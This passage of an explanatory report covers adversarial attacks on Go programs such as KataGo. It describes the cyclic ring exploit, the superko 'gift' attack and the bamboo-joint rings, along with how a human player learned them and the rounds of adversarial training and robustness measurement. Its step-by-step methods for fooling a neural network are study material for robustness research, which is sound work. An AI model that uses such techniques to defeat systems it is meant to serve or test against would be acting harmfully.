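- More search might lead the victim to form fewer rings without judging them any better. The researchers compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore unlikely to eat a poisonous one.

The 50 games at 1 million visits help to separate these causes. The victim fell into a lost position in 46 of them, or 92 per cent, counting five that the adversary went on to lose after trapping a ring. The victim was clearly still forming rings and misjudging them. With only 50 games, the true rate could be from about 81 to 98 per cent, so even a search of 1 million visits may have done little to keep the victim out of lost positions.

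Search did help the victim use the escapes that the adversary left open. In all five of these positions, the adversary found the winning move when it simulated the victim's search. If simulation had turned all five losses into wins without turning any wins into losses, the adversary's win rate would have been 92 per cent instead of 82. The researchers did not replay the 41 wins to check whether simulation would have changed any of them.

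The researchers also tested simulation of the victim's search in full games, using a less trained version of the adversary with 128 visits against a victim with 8,192. Its win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, but unevenly, which they attributed to playing only 48 games at each setting. A slightly earlier version with 200 visits won every game when it simulated the victim's search in full, but did worse when it used a prediction that required less computation. The finished adversary gained nothing from simulation against victims with up to 128 visits, because it was already winning almost every game.

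### Searching the same positions again

Testing the victim on fixed positions avoids most of these problems, because the adversary is not involved. Pelrine took ten games that the 2022 network had lost with 1,600 visits a move and found the last position in each where the network could still have won. He chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, since many others contain threats that only postpone the outcome. The researchers then gave the network more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. They did the same with six positions where the capture came only three moves after the victim's mistake.

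| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Ten positions: inconclusive move | Ten positions: losing move | Six three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

More search helped. A search of 500,000 visits solved all but one of the three-move traps. The last one was still unsolved at 1 million visits but was solved at 2.5 million.

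The number of moves to look ahead does not fully explain these results. Three moves is a short way for a Go program to look ahead, yet a search of 5,000 visits did not expose any of the six traps. This is probably because the search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring, so it can neglect the key move for thousands of playouts.

The ten positions all came from games the network had lost, so the test could show extra search correcting an error but not introducing a new one. The sample is also small, and Pelrine selected it by hand. More importantly, the positions came from games played by an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with at most 256 visits.

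### How the adversary adapted

The finished adversary set deeper traps than the older version. To measure this, the researchers randomly sampled 25 of the older version's wins against a victim with 1,600 visits and 25 of the finished version's wins against a victim with 10 million. They replaced one game that involved an abnormally complicated triple ko. In each game they counted the moves to capture, assuming the fastest possible capture but including any delaying moves the victim had actually played.

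The average distance rose from 6.36 moves in the older sample to 8.36 in the newer one. If the two samples had the same underlying average, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. Six games in the older sample had a distance of three moves, while none in the newer sample had a distance below five.

Part of the increase could come from selection, because a victim with 10 million visits escapes many shallow traps and the sample includes only games it lost. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect cannot be substantial, because the adversary still won about three quarters of its games at that setting. But leaving the six three-move games out of the older sample raises its average to 7.42, which would account for about half of the increase. Six of 25 games is close to the share the adversary lost at 10 million visits. This estimate of the effect is probably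 too high, because the adversary's own mistakes accounted for more than half of its losses at 1 million visits.

Searching deeper takes the victim much more computation. If it has to consider three plausible moves at every turn, for example, looking two moves further ahead means examining nine times as many lines. The attacker can increase the depth required with less effort, for instance by giving the stones around the ring more liberties. Tseng and colleagues point out that in a cyclic attack the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the loss.

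The researchers then tested much deeper search on five positions from randomly chosen games that the finished adversary had won against a victim with 1 million visits. Each position was the victim's last chance to win. They gave the network 1 billion visits, about 100 times as many as programs typically use in tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five positions.

This result is consistent with the earlier test, in which 500,000 visits solved eight positions out of ten. Those ten traps had needed to fool only a search of 1,600 visits, whereas these five had already fooled a search of 1 million. But five positions are too few to show that 1 billion visits would almost always fail. Even if such a search solved half the positions like these, it would fail on all five about 3 per cent of the time.

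### Measuring what extra search buys

Inference-compute robustness is Tseng and colleagues' term for a program's ability to overcome its weaknesses by computing more before each move. Against a particular opponent, it is how quickly the program's win rate rises as it searches more. Its overall robustness is the slowest such rise against any opponent that an attacker could produce. As with exploitability, testing a program against a few trained adversaries can show that its robustness is low but cannot prove that it is high.

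The measure needs a baseline, because Go programs get stronger against everyone when they search more. Tseng and colleagues use the program's win rate against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search raises the program's win rate much more slowly against an adversary than against the copy, the adversary is exploiting a weakness that more search does not readily fix.

By a rough Elo comparison, extra search helped the 2022 network less against the adversary than it helped an older KataGo network in ordinary play. Raising search from 4,096 to 1 million visits cut the adversary's win rate from 97.3 to 82 per cent, a gain for the 2022 network of about 360 points, or 150 for each tenfold increase. Going from 1 million to 10 million gained about 100 more. Wang and colleagues estimated that the older network gains 834 points in ordinary play between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or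 about 490 for each tenfold increase. The gain in ordinary play is probably smaller at millions of visits, so the true gap may be narrower.

Tseng and colleagues found that networks later trained against such attacks needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat fixed copies of themselves. Some other adversaries worked only against shallow search and quickly lost their advantage as the victim searched more.

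### Deeper search as an alarm

A user could try to detect errors by running a deep search after a shallow one and flagging every position where the two choose different moves. In the older adversary's ten positions, a search of 500,000 visits would have flagged nine, counting the one where it preferred an inconclusive move. In the five positions from the finished adversary's games, even 1 billion visits might have flagged none, because the deep search still chose a losing move in each. It may have estimated a lower chance of winning than the shallow search did, but Wang and colleagues recorded only the moves.

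Deeper search only partly fixes this error and does not reliably detect it. It corrects many mistakes when the trap is shallow, sometimes with a practical amount of computation, but an adversary trained against more search can set traps that deeper search still misses. If a deep search and a shallow one both judge a large ring of stones to be safe, their agreement is weak evidence that it is, because both rely on the same network.

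The alarm's usefulness also depends on how often it would go off in ordinary games, where deep and shallow searches often choose different moves of nearly equal value. The published tests do not measure this, since they used only positions that an expert already knew the victim had misplayed. Researchers could run both searches on a large random sample of positions from ordinary games and from the adversary's games, and record the estimated chances of winning as well as the moves. This would give the rate of false alarms and a better estimate of how many errors the alarm misses.

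## How people learned the attack and what they needed

KataGo's estimates showed little sign of its error, but a person could learn to exploit it from game records. Kellin Pelrine studied the original cyclic adversary's games and then beat several programs with the same method, without computer help during play.

Wang and colleagues call Pelrine a Go expert, while newspapers called him an amateur. Both descriptions are accurate. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives his rank as 6 dan, from the American ratings database, and compares this to an international master in chess. The usual amateur scale ends at 7 dan and professionals have a separate scale, so Pelrine was a strong amateur, one grade below the top amateur rank.

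### Pelrine's games

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games on KGS | 14 wins in 15 |
| JBXKata005 | 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones for the bot | Won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 |

JBXKata005 is a customised version of KataGo that someone unconnected with the researchers ran on KGS. It held 9 dan, the highest rank the server displays, and was the strongest bot there at the time. It won only one even game against Pelrine, who had captured its ring but was too far behind elsewhere. A human professional given nine handicap stones would beat any opponent practically every time.

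Fifteen games leave some doubt about the true win rate, which could be as low as 68 per cent. The wins at 100,000 visits show that a person can beat these programs at that setting, but not how often. The KataGo network in that game was newer than the one from 2022. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, had trained it for a tournament, and *Human games* rates it at least as strong as the 2022 network.

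Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary, which had won only 6 per cent of its games. The comparison is rough, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and only 4,096 in the nine games against Pelrine. But a person who understands the plan can adjust it when an opponent replies unexpectedly, whereas the adversary kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it was playing another program.

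Pelrine also had much less access than the adversary did. On KGS he saw only the moves that JBXKata005 played, and he did not have thousands of practice games against it.

### One game from the published diagrams

Wang and colleagues show four positions from Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits. Pelrine played White.

- By move 36, he had placed a small group in the upper right for KataGo to surround.
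- By move 95, KataGo's stones formed most of a ring around it. Pelrine had arranged the position so that Black's best move was to fill the gap.
- By move 122, White had surrounded the ring, but Black still had time to defend it.
- By move 210, none of Black's stones in the upper right could escape, and KataGo resigned.

The move that completed the ring was good by ordinary standards, so Pelrine did not have to wait for a blunder to get the shape he wanted. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to defend while it still could.

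The other published games went much the same way, but Pelrine took risks that would be unwise against an opponent who could see the danger. Against Leela Zero, he tried to encircle the ring instead of playing a safe move that would have connected his stones. Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 199. In an even game against JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, although it still had several liberties. The bot did not resign until move 237.

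The attack was harder to set up in the game with nine handicap stones, because the bot's extra stones surrounded the area from the start. The encirclement Pelrine completed at move 141 had many defects, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives human players a recipe that follows the same plan, with some added advice. It recommends that the player start filling the ring's liberties even if a careful count shows that the race is lost, because the program will probably play elsewhere. The player can also ignore many of the program's attacks, though doing this against a person of similar strength would usually lose the game quickly.

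### What the newspapers reported

The Financial Times first reported Pelrine's win in February 2023, in *Man Beats AI at Go*. The American Go Association reprinted the article's opening, which described him as "one level below the top amateur ranking" and presented the win as a surprise reversal of AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol.

The Financial Times also quoted Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell, two of the 2023 paper's authors. Gleave put the error down to the tactic's rarity. Russell said "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines" and that such systems can understand only the specific situations they have met before. That second claim is too broad for KataGo, which reaches new positions in almost every game and plays nearly all of them well. It has trouble with a particular kind of unfamiliar position.

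Engadget, in *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, called Pelrine a "strong amateur" and said he won without further computer help. Vice's *A human amateur beat a top go playing AI* mentioned "suggestions from another computer program", which readers could easily take to mean advice during the games, but Pelrine had learned the method beforehand from the adversary's records.

### Other players who used the attack

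Other people were using the attack before newspapers wrote about it. In February 2023, a player recalled in RobertJasiek's *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on the Go forum Life In 19x19, that a 5-kyu player on OGS had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. The adversary's first cyclic games had appeared at the end of November 2022, so this player succeeded within a few weeks. A 5-kyu player is an intermediate amateur, ten grades below Pelrine. The thread does not give the program's settings, so the report is weak evidence about strong programs, but it suggests that the attack does not always require a strong amateur.

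A poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them nine handicap stones. By the time Wang and colleagues published in mid-2023, players had also used cyclic attacks against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Gleave and colleagues link to a video that teaches the method and to example games against Sai and FineArt.

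The evidence about Golaxy is weaker. The same Bilibili poster showed that Golaxy misjudged test positions containing rings, but players may not be able to reach such positions in a real game. Nobody seems to have published a win over Golaxy.

### Repeating the attack on later networks

KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic positions in December 2022. In 2024, Pelrine played against a network from December 2023, after a year of this training. He again studied the games of new adversaries and copied their methods by hand. He also played the vision transformer program that Tseng's team had built.

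| Network | Visits | Method | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | "Gift" attack | Won after some failures, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits all failed |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Ring around an elaborate inside group | More than 20 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Larger ring | Won on the third attempt |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring like the original adversary's | Easiest of the four, according to Tseng and colleagues |

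These are single wins after varying numbers of failures, so they don't give a win rate. Pelrine could also keep trying against a program that didn't learn between games. Still, he had won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, whereas with one method he now needed more than 20 attempts to win once at 512 visits. The additional training probably made KataGo harder for a person to beat.

**The elaborate ring.** Pelrine won this game on 19 May 2024, playing Black. According to the game notes in *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project website, he spent the first 47 moves outlining the inside group. He then induced KataGo to give its future ring an eye, and the ring was practically complete by move 232. He had reached a similar stage in earlier attempts, but KataGo detected the danger in time.

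This time, at move 277, he filled one of the ring's liberties and also threatened to cut off a tail of white stones attached to the ring. If White had connected the tail, the whole ring would have died. White played elsewhere and Black captured the tail. White could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the inside group. But White played elsewhere again at move 280, and Black filled another liberty, which decided the game.

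Pelrine thinks the trick worked because cutting off the tail was a valuable move by itself. KataGo's search may therefore have focused less on how the move affected the ring. KataGo made the same critical mistake with 4,096 visits, so the trick might work against deeper search too. The adversary he was copying does not seem to use double threats like this one. It may rely on subtler weaknesses in the network, which it could find by querying the network directly, or Pelrine may have missed part of its method.

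**The larger ring.** Pelrine won this game on 4 July 2024, again playing Black. He aimed for a big ring and deepened the trap by giving his surrounding groups many liberties. He also let the ring make an eye, because this had helped in some earlier attacks. The main difficulty was the size of the inside group, because if it was too large, KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones.

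KataGo made its eye at move 142, an odd choice when there were still points to take elsewhere. By move 180 the ring was threatening to break out, but KataGo then let Pelrine wall it off. At move 232, KataGo could have attacked a black group in the upper left and forced a seki, which would have given it enough time to capture one of the other surrounding groups. It didn't, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

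Pelrine beat the transformer at a setting that Tseng and colleagues estimate to be around the level of a top professional. His inside group resembled those in some of the original adversary's wins, and he again gave the surrounding groups plenty of liberties. This method did not depend on details of KataGo's style of play.

In the **gift attack**, which does not use a ring, the adversary sets up a place where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and would then need to recapture one. If the superko rule forbids the recapture, an adversary group that should have been dead gets a second eye and lives.

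Pelrine, playing White, won a game this way on 10 March 2024. He prepared three such places and declined KataGo's first gift, because taking it would have let Black threaten four stones and then recapture legally. He later accepted two gifts, and the second brought his largest dead group back to life.

KataGo was playing without search in that game. At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine could build the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the gift. Tseng and colleagues think the attack needs a delicate balance, because KataGo plays elsewhere if there are valuable moves there, and otherwise searches the gift more closely and finds the problem. An adversary that can query the network can apparently keep this balance at 512 visits, although it too struggles against much deeper search. In a cyclic attack, the player only has to keep the danger hidden in one part of the board. People could therefore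 use the cyclic attack at high visit counts, while the gift attack worked for them only when KataGo played without search.

### Who did what

| Task | Who or what did it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the error | The adversary's training | About a million games against frozen networks and the ability to query them |
| Recognising the pattern | Pelrine | Game records and a strong amateur's knowledge of Go |
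| Explaining it | David Wu | Knowledge of the network's design and tests on edited positions |
| Checking it | The rules of Go, then deeper searches on selected positions | Finished games and a strong player to find the decisive moves |
| Using it without help | Pelrine, then others | Game records, a written recipe or a video, and practice |

The search was not fully automatic, because the team had to block the passing exploit and then decide to let a discouraging training run continue. Once the adversary had captured a large ring and won on points, the result was enough to show that KataGo had gone wrong, without relying on the adversary's judgement or Pelrine's. Finding the last move that could have saved the game was harder and required Pelrine's expertise, and KataGo's deeper searches confirmed many of his answers.

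People could learn the later attack because the adversary had settled on a plan that can be described in a few sentences. Pelrine found no consistent strategy in its early games. Those games were much like the unreadable attack described by a commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, in which the adversary would make reasonable but unremarkable moves, KataGo would reply badly, and the adversary would eventually win without any plan that a person could identify.

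Wu tested his explanation by editing positions and watching how the network's forecast of who would own each point changed. In the forum thread, RobertJasiek asked how he could know what the network had learned without taking it apart, and Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" He also mentioned that in much shallower networks he had trained years earlier, the effect of an eye on the forecast faded with distance, so they did not predict that distant stones in the same living group were definitely safe. A colleague had also done a little unpublished work on KataGo's activations.

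Pelrine won without knowing whether Wu's explanation was correct. He only needed to know which shape to build and that KataGo would probably neglect it. The explanation was more useful for predicting which other programs might share the error and for working out how to remove it through training.

Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued about whether a human had really beaten the machine. One thought it misleading to say so, because the strategy came from a search that used a sizeable fraction of KataGo's training compute. The post's author replied that a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a flaw in his favourite opening, and beats him with it has still won the game. The commenter answered that the win would be doubtful if the preparation had involved millions of queries to a simulated Carlsen.

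The author argued that a player can't memorise every possible continuation, so the computer has to supply an idea that the player can apply to new positions. Pelrine's games fit this description well. He used the idea against programs the adversary had rarely beaten, and he added a double threat that the adversary did not seem to use. But his wins are weak evidence about whether a person working alone could have found the idea.

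### Could people have found it without the search?

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the error in that time. They did not know about it themselves until they had trained the adversary.

Gleave and colleagues also suggested that the passing exploit had survived for years perhaps because it did not work under human rules, and that players might otherwise have found it long ago. The ring error counts against this reasoning, because it worked under ordinary rules against strong settings, and there is still no known case of a player using it before the adversary did.

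However, Wu wrote in the forum thread that the misjudgement itself was first found "in like 2020 or 2021", and that he had tested other programs around that time. The Financial Times had called the flaw "previously unknown", which is true of the winning method but apparently not of the misjudgement. In an appendix that draws on discussions with Wu, Wang and colleagues make the more careful claim that nobody knew a player could exploit the weakness consistently.

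Wu gave the date from memory about two years later, and he does not say who noticed the error or in what position. Someone may have come across it while analysing a game. Go players already had a name, the two-headed dragon, for a ring that stays alive with eyes that would be false in most other groups. KataGo's public discussions from 2020 and 2021 might show when people first saw the error and whether anyone suggested playing for it.

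KataGo's developers had added variations of the flying dagger to its training before the attack appeared, but they added cyclic positions only afterward. They had probably not thought the ring error mattered much in practice. Large rings in danger are so rare that a player could use KataGo for years without meeting one. Noticing a wrong evaluation in one odd position also doesn't teach a player how to produce that position in every game, and people learned how to do that from the adversary's games.

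People had found other errors by hand. Some programs failed to see that an opponent was about to capture a very large group, and KataGo's developers reduced this problem by including liberty counts in the network's input. Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, built a position that KataGo misplayed, and it inspired the project. In it, Black has several disconnected groups and a simple way to win, which is to join them all and then capture a large white group. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black connects those two. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any pair. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40 per cent of the time.

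Dennis's position shows that a person can find a serious error without a trained adversary, but the position is very unlike anything that occurs in a real game. Wang and colleagues single out the cyclic weakness because it affects the best programs even when they search a great deal, consistently wins the game, and does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. The known human discoveries lacked at least one of these properties.

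A player exploring alone would also have had little encouragement to continue. The attack gives up most of the board and starts a capturing race that often looks lost, and the program's estimate shows no sign of trouble until near the end. A person who stopped halfway would have lost another game to KataGo. The adversary was not guided by expectations about what should work, and it could play a million games.

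The method was easy to use once people knew about it, but it may not have been easy to work out from Wu's observation. Three years without a known exploit is good evidence that ordinary use of KataGo was a poor way to find one. It is weaker evidence about what a deliberate human effort could have done, because nobody is known to have tried.

Researchers could test whether knowing where a program errs is enough to learn to beat it, using a newly found weakness that players have not heard of. They could show one group of strong players a few misjudged positions and another group the adversary's winning games, then let both practise against the same program. If the first group also learned to win, knowing where the program errs would be enough. Researchers can no longer run this test fairly with rings because most strong players now know the method.

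## Attempts to remove the weakness and the new attacks that followed

KataGo's developers began training it against cyclic attacks in December 2022, weeks after the first such games appeared. The training stopped the original cyclic adversary, but new adversaries trained against the improved networks beat them. Researchers who trained the 2022 network in a similar way, but much more heavily, got the same result.

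### Starting games from chosen positions

KataGo already learned about rare situations by starting some self-play games from positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches, such as variations of the flying dagger. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14 per cent of its games start this way. The developers wrote a set of cyclic positions by hand, modelled on the original adversary's games, and started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from them. Go players online then found other kinds of cyclic position that KataGo misjudged. The developers added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent.

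Adversarial training means training a system on attacks against it. In KataGo's version, the program plays against itself from the chosen position, searching before every move as usual. No one has to label the dead groups, because when one side finds the capture, the player whose ring-shaped group is captured loses, and the value head trains on that result.

This training took several hundred million steps to show its full effect. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against that month's network at 600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against that network for roughly another 1,150 GPU-days. The retrained adversary won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

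The defence took little computation. Tseng estimates that KataGo used about 10,400 GPU-days between its last network without cyclic training and its strongest network of December 2023. If three games in a thousand started from cyclic positions and each took as much computation as an ordinary game, those games used about 30 GPU-days.

The December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May network. It also used a newer design that plays better than the 2022 network with about as much computation per position. It is superhuman with only 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against it, which won in quite different ways.

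### The gift attack

The researchers wanted one of the new adversaries to find something other than a cyclic attack. They started from an early version of the original adversary, the first to beat the 2022 network without search, because it had not yet settled on that strategy. After about 1,700 more GPU-days of training, it won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

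Its method depends on the superko rule. In outline, there are three neighbouring points in a row, P, Q and R. The adversary's group encloses P and has stones on both sides of Q, while the victim's stones surround R. The victim also has a stone on Q, and P and R are empty. The adversary's group has one eye elsewhere and cannot make a second one here, so it is dead as long as the victim plays sensibly. Then:

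1. The victim plays on P, for no good reason. Its stones on P and Q now share a single liberty, R.
2. The adversary plays on R and captures both stones.
3. The victim would like to play on Q and capture the stone on R. That would put the board back exactly as it was before the victim's move on P, so superko forbids it.
4. The victim plays elsewhere. The adversary plays on Q, which makes P an eye, and its group lives.

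The victim could have avoided this by playing on R instead of P. It can also escape after the gift if it has a strong enough threat elsewhere. Once the adversary answers, the board has two new stones, so recapturing no longer repeats a position. The adversary therefore needs solid groups that give the victim few threats.

*Positional adversarial training* follows one of these games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning reached 98 per cent by move 24. The adversary later placed stones inside KataGo's territory, where they should have died. From move 206, KataGo repeatedly offered two stones, at first harmlessly. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, after which its group would come back to life if KataGo offered two stones there again. KataGo did so at move 344 and could not recapture, and three moves later the group had two eyes. KataGo still seemed to be ahead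 until it made the same mistake on the left at move 366. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

The adversary won nine of ten randomly sampled games, by 10.5 to 105.5 points. Most of these margins are much smaller than those of the cyclic attack, so the adversary has to keep the score fairly close on the rest of the board.

The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo trained under superko rules and its input marks the moves they forbid. Even if the recapture were legal, the gift would gain nothing. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has generalised too far. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, usually after a different order of moves, and the gift does no harm there. The superko rule almost never affects who wins, so training has done little to teach the network the case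 where it does.

The problem lies only two or three moves ahead, and a longer search finds it. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once the victim uses more than about 1,000 visits.

The adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. However, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift games. He thinks the adversary is specialised in steering the December 2023 network towards those positions. If so, the error already existed during the earlier search, which found the ring but missed this error.

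### New rings against newer networks

Tseng and colleagues trained the other new adversary starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, repeatedly switching its target to KataGo's latest network over several months. After another 1,098 GPU-days of training, it beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

The original adversary had built many kinds of inside group, but this one almost always built the same shape. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack it and that the adversary therefore had to be more exact. The adversary also won or lost by large margins. In ten sample games at 65,536 visits, it won three by 115.5 to 133.5 points and lost seven by 183.5 to 281.5.

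The researchers told KataGo's developers about both attacks, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from them to the training. This time the training worked faster. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 per cent to 3 per cent against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary won none of its 200 games against that network at 512 visits.

Tseng's team then trained the May 2023 adversary further, this time against the May 2024 network. After only 293 more GPU-days, it won 75 per cent of its games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped, because games against a victim that searches deeply required too much compute.

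The new adversary built larger, more elongated rings. In one game at 65,536 visits, KataGo lost the game by closing the ring at move 198, and the capture came at move 233. The adversary also won 35 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, a higher rate than that of the adversary that had trained against that network for nearly four times as long. The researchers guess that the earlier adversary had happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

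KataGo's developers could therefore remove a particular attack with little effort once they had examples of it. But the network did not learn enough from those examples to handle a ring of a different size or with different stones inside. A few such games in every thousand may have been too few, and training on a larger share could test this.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tried to remove the weakness with iterated adversarial training, which trains a victim and an adversary in turn. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they froze the adversary and trained the victim against it until the victim's win rate stopped rising, then froze the victim and trained the adversary.

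The researchers had the victim play whole games against the adversary, whereas KataGo's developers had started games from hand-picked positions. Playing whole games takes more computation because each game has to reach a ring first, but nobody has to recognise the attack or write examples of it.

A victim that only played the adversary might have forgotten how to play ordinary Go. Trials suggested that about 90 per cent of its training positions should come from self-play. With 80 per cent or less, the network often became weaker, and with 95 per cent or more, it learned the defence more slowly. A self-play game supplies twice as many moves for the policy head to learn from, because the victim plays both sides. The researchers therefore made 82 per cent of the games self-play and 18 per cent games against the adversary, which gives

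(0.82 × 2) ÷ (0.82 × 2 + 0.18) ≈ 0.90

They also cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, to a tenth of KataGo's default. At the default rate, the victim lost a lot of strength early in training.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the victim used in the attack's training | Adversary's inside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Small and alive |
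| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Very large |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Less consistent |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Small |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | Small |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Small |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Includes kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Includes kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Small diamond |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | | |

The defence figures are small because the victims learned quickly. Each soon won more than 95 per cent of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and the first victim stopped improving after 14 of its 61 GPU-days. The victims also kept beating every earlier adversary, probably because their training data still included games from all earlier rounds.

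The defended programs rarely won every game, even against adversaries that would lose to amateurs, and they still lost often when they used only a few visits. The adversaries kept finding rings that worked, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. The researchers think a person who could defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against them all.

Attacking took 18 times as much computation as defending. The ratio depends partly on when the researchers stopped each run, and some of the attack computation was wasteful. They think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting the adversary directly against the final victim at very few visits. The first attack also used 703 GPU-days with inefficient settings, and the 238 in the table is their estimate for the same attack with efficient settings.

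### How the final victim fared

The last adversary in the series trained against the final victim, which was not trained further afterwards. The adversary won 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. It also won 36 per cent at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not trained against.

A real attacker would probably not have the earlier victims to practise on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. Its total training took 1,401 GPU-days, about 5 per cent of the computation used to train the final victim. It won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits.

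The new adversary found a different kind of ring, which relies on bamboo joints. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The connection is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner takes the other. The adversary gets the victim to form a long ring connected by several of these joints, and leaves many of its own stones in atari nearby. It then threatens to split a joint. When the victim connects, it fills a liberty that the ring needs, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

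Another new adversary started from the fully trained original. After 211 more GPU-days, it won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits. It begins by passing for several moves. When it passes as Black, the victim could pass too and win on komi, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. With that setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. The researchers think the adversary would have found another cyclic attack if it had trained with the setting off.

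Deeper search cut the win rates of both fresh adversaries to 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096 visits. *Iterated adversarial training* also reports this drop for the bamboo-joint attack. The original adversary had won 97 per cent of its games against the untreated 2022 network at the same depth. The nine rounds therefore made the victim harder to beat, at least for an attacker starting afresh.

The fresh adversaries used 600 visits a move, but searching more than the victim does not fully explain their wins against victims with 512 visits. When they and the gift adversary played with no search, they won between 13 and 29 per cent of their games against these victims. With 64 visits, they won between 55 and 91 per cent.

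The added protection made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the 2022 network beat the final victim in 66 per cent of games, a gap of about 107 Elo points. The final victim is still far stronger than any human, with an estimated Elo rating of 5,017. The network without this protection remains the better choice for analysing ordinary games, which helps to explain why KataGo's developers use much less adversarial training.

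### What it costs to find an attack

Tseng and colleagues propose a measure for comparing defences, which they call training-compute robustness. It is the least computation that anyone would need to train an adversary that beats a given victim at a chosen rate. In the notation used earlier, where W(μ, π) is the share of games that μ wins against π,

robustness of π at level *p* = smallest training cost of any adversary μ with W(μ, π) ≥ 1 − *p*

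The adversary may not use more computation per move than the victim. Dividing the computation needed to train the adversary by the computation used to train the victim gives a relative figure. For *p* = 0.5, this figure can't exceed 1, because repeating the victim's training would be enough.

Each successful attack puts an upper limit on its victim's robustness. For example, the bamboo-joint attack shows that the final victim's relative robustness at 512 visits is at most 5 per cent for *p* = 0.19. The true value may be much lower, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary.

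| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Share of victim's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 network | 4,096 | Original, trained further | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | Cyclic, with a fixed inside shape | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | 4,096 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 75% | 9% |
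| Final victim of the nine rounds | 512 | Bamboo joints | 81% | 5% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | 4,096 | Last of the series | 59% | 26% |

These shares count all the training behind each adversary, including the versions it started from. Counted this way, the attack on the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days, about 1.7 times as many as the original attack. KataGo's own training had nearly doubled by then, so the compute needed for a successful attack, relative to KataGo's training, had hardly changed after more than a year of cyclic training. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only the last 293 of those GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the victim's training.

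The 26 per cent for the last adversary in the series is harder to interpret because it includes the compute for all nine attacks, and the first eight also count towards the victim's training. The ninth attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, or under 4 per cent.

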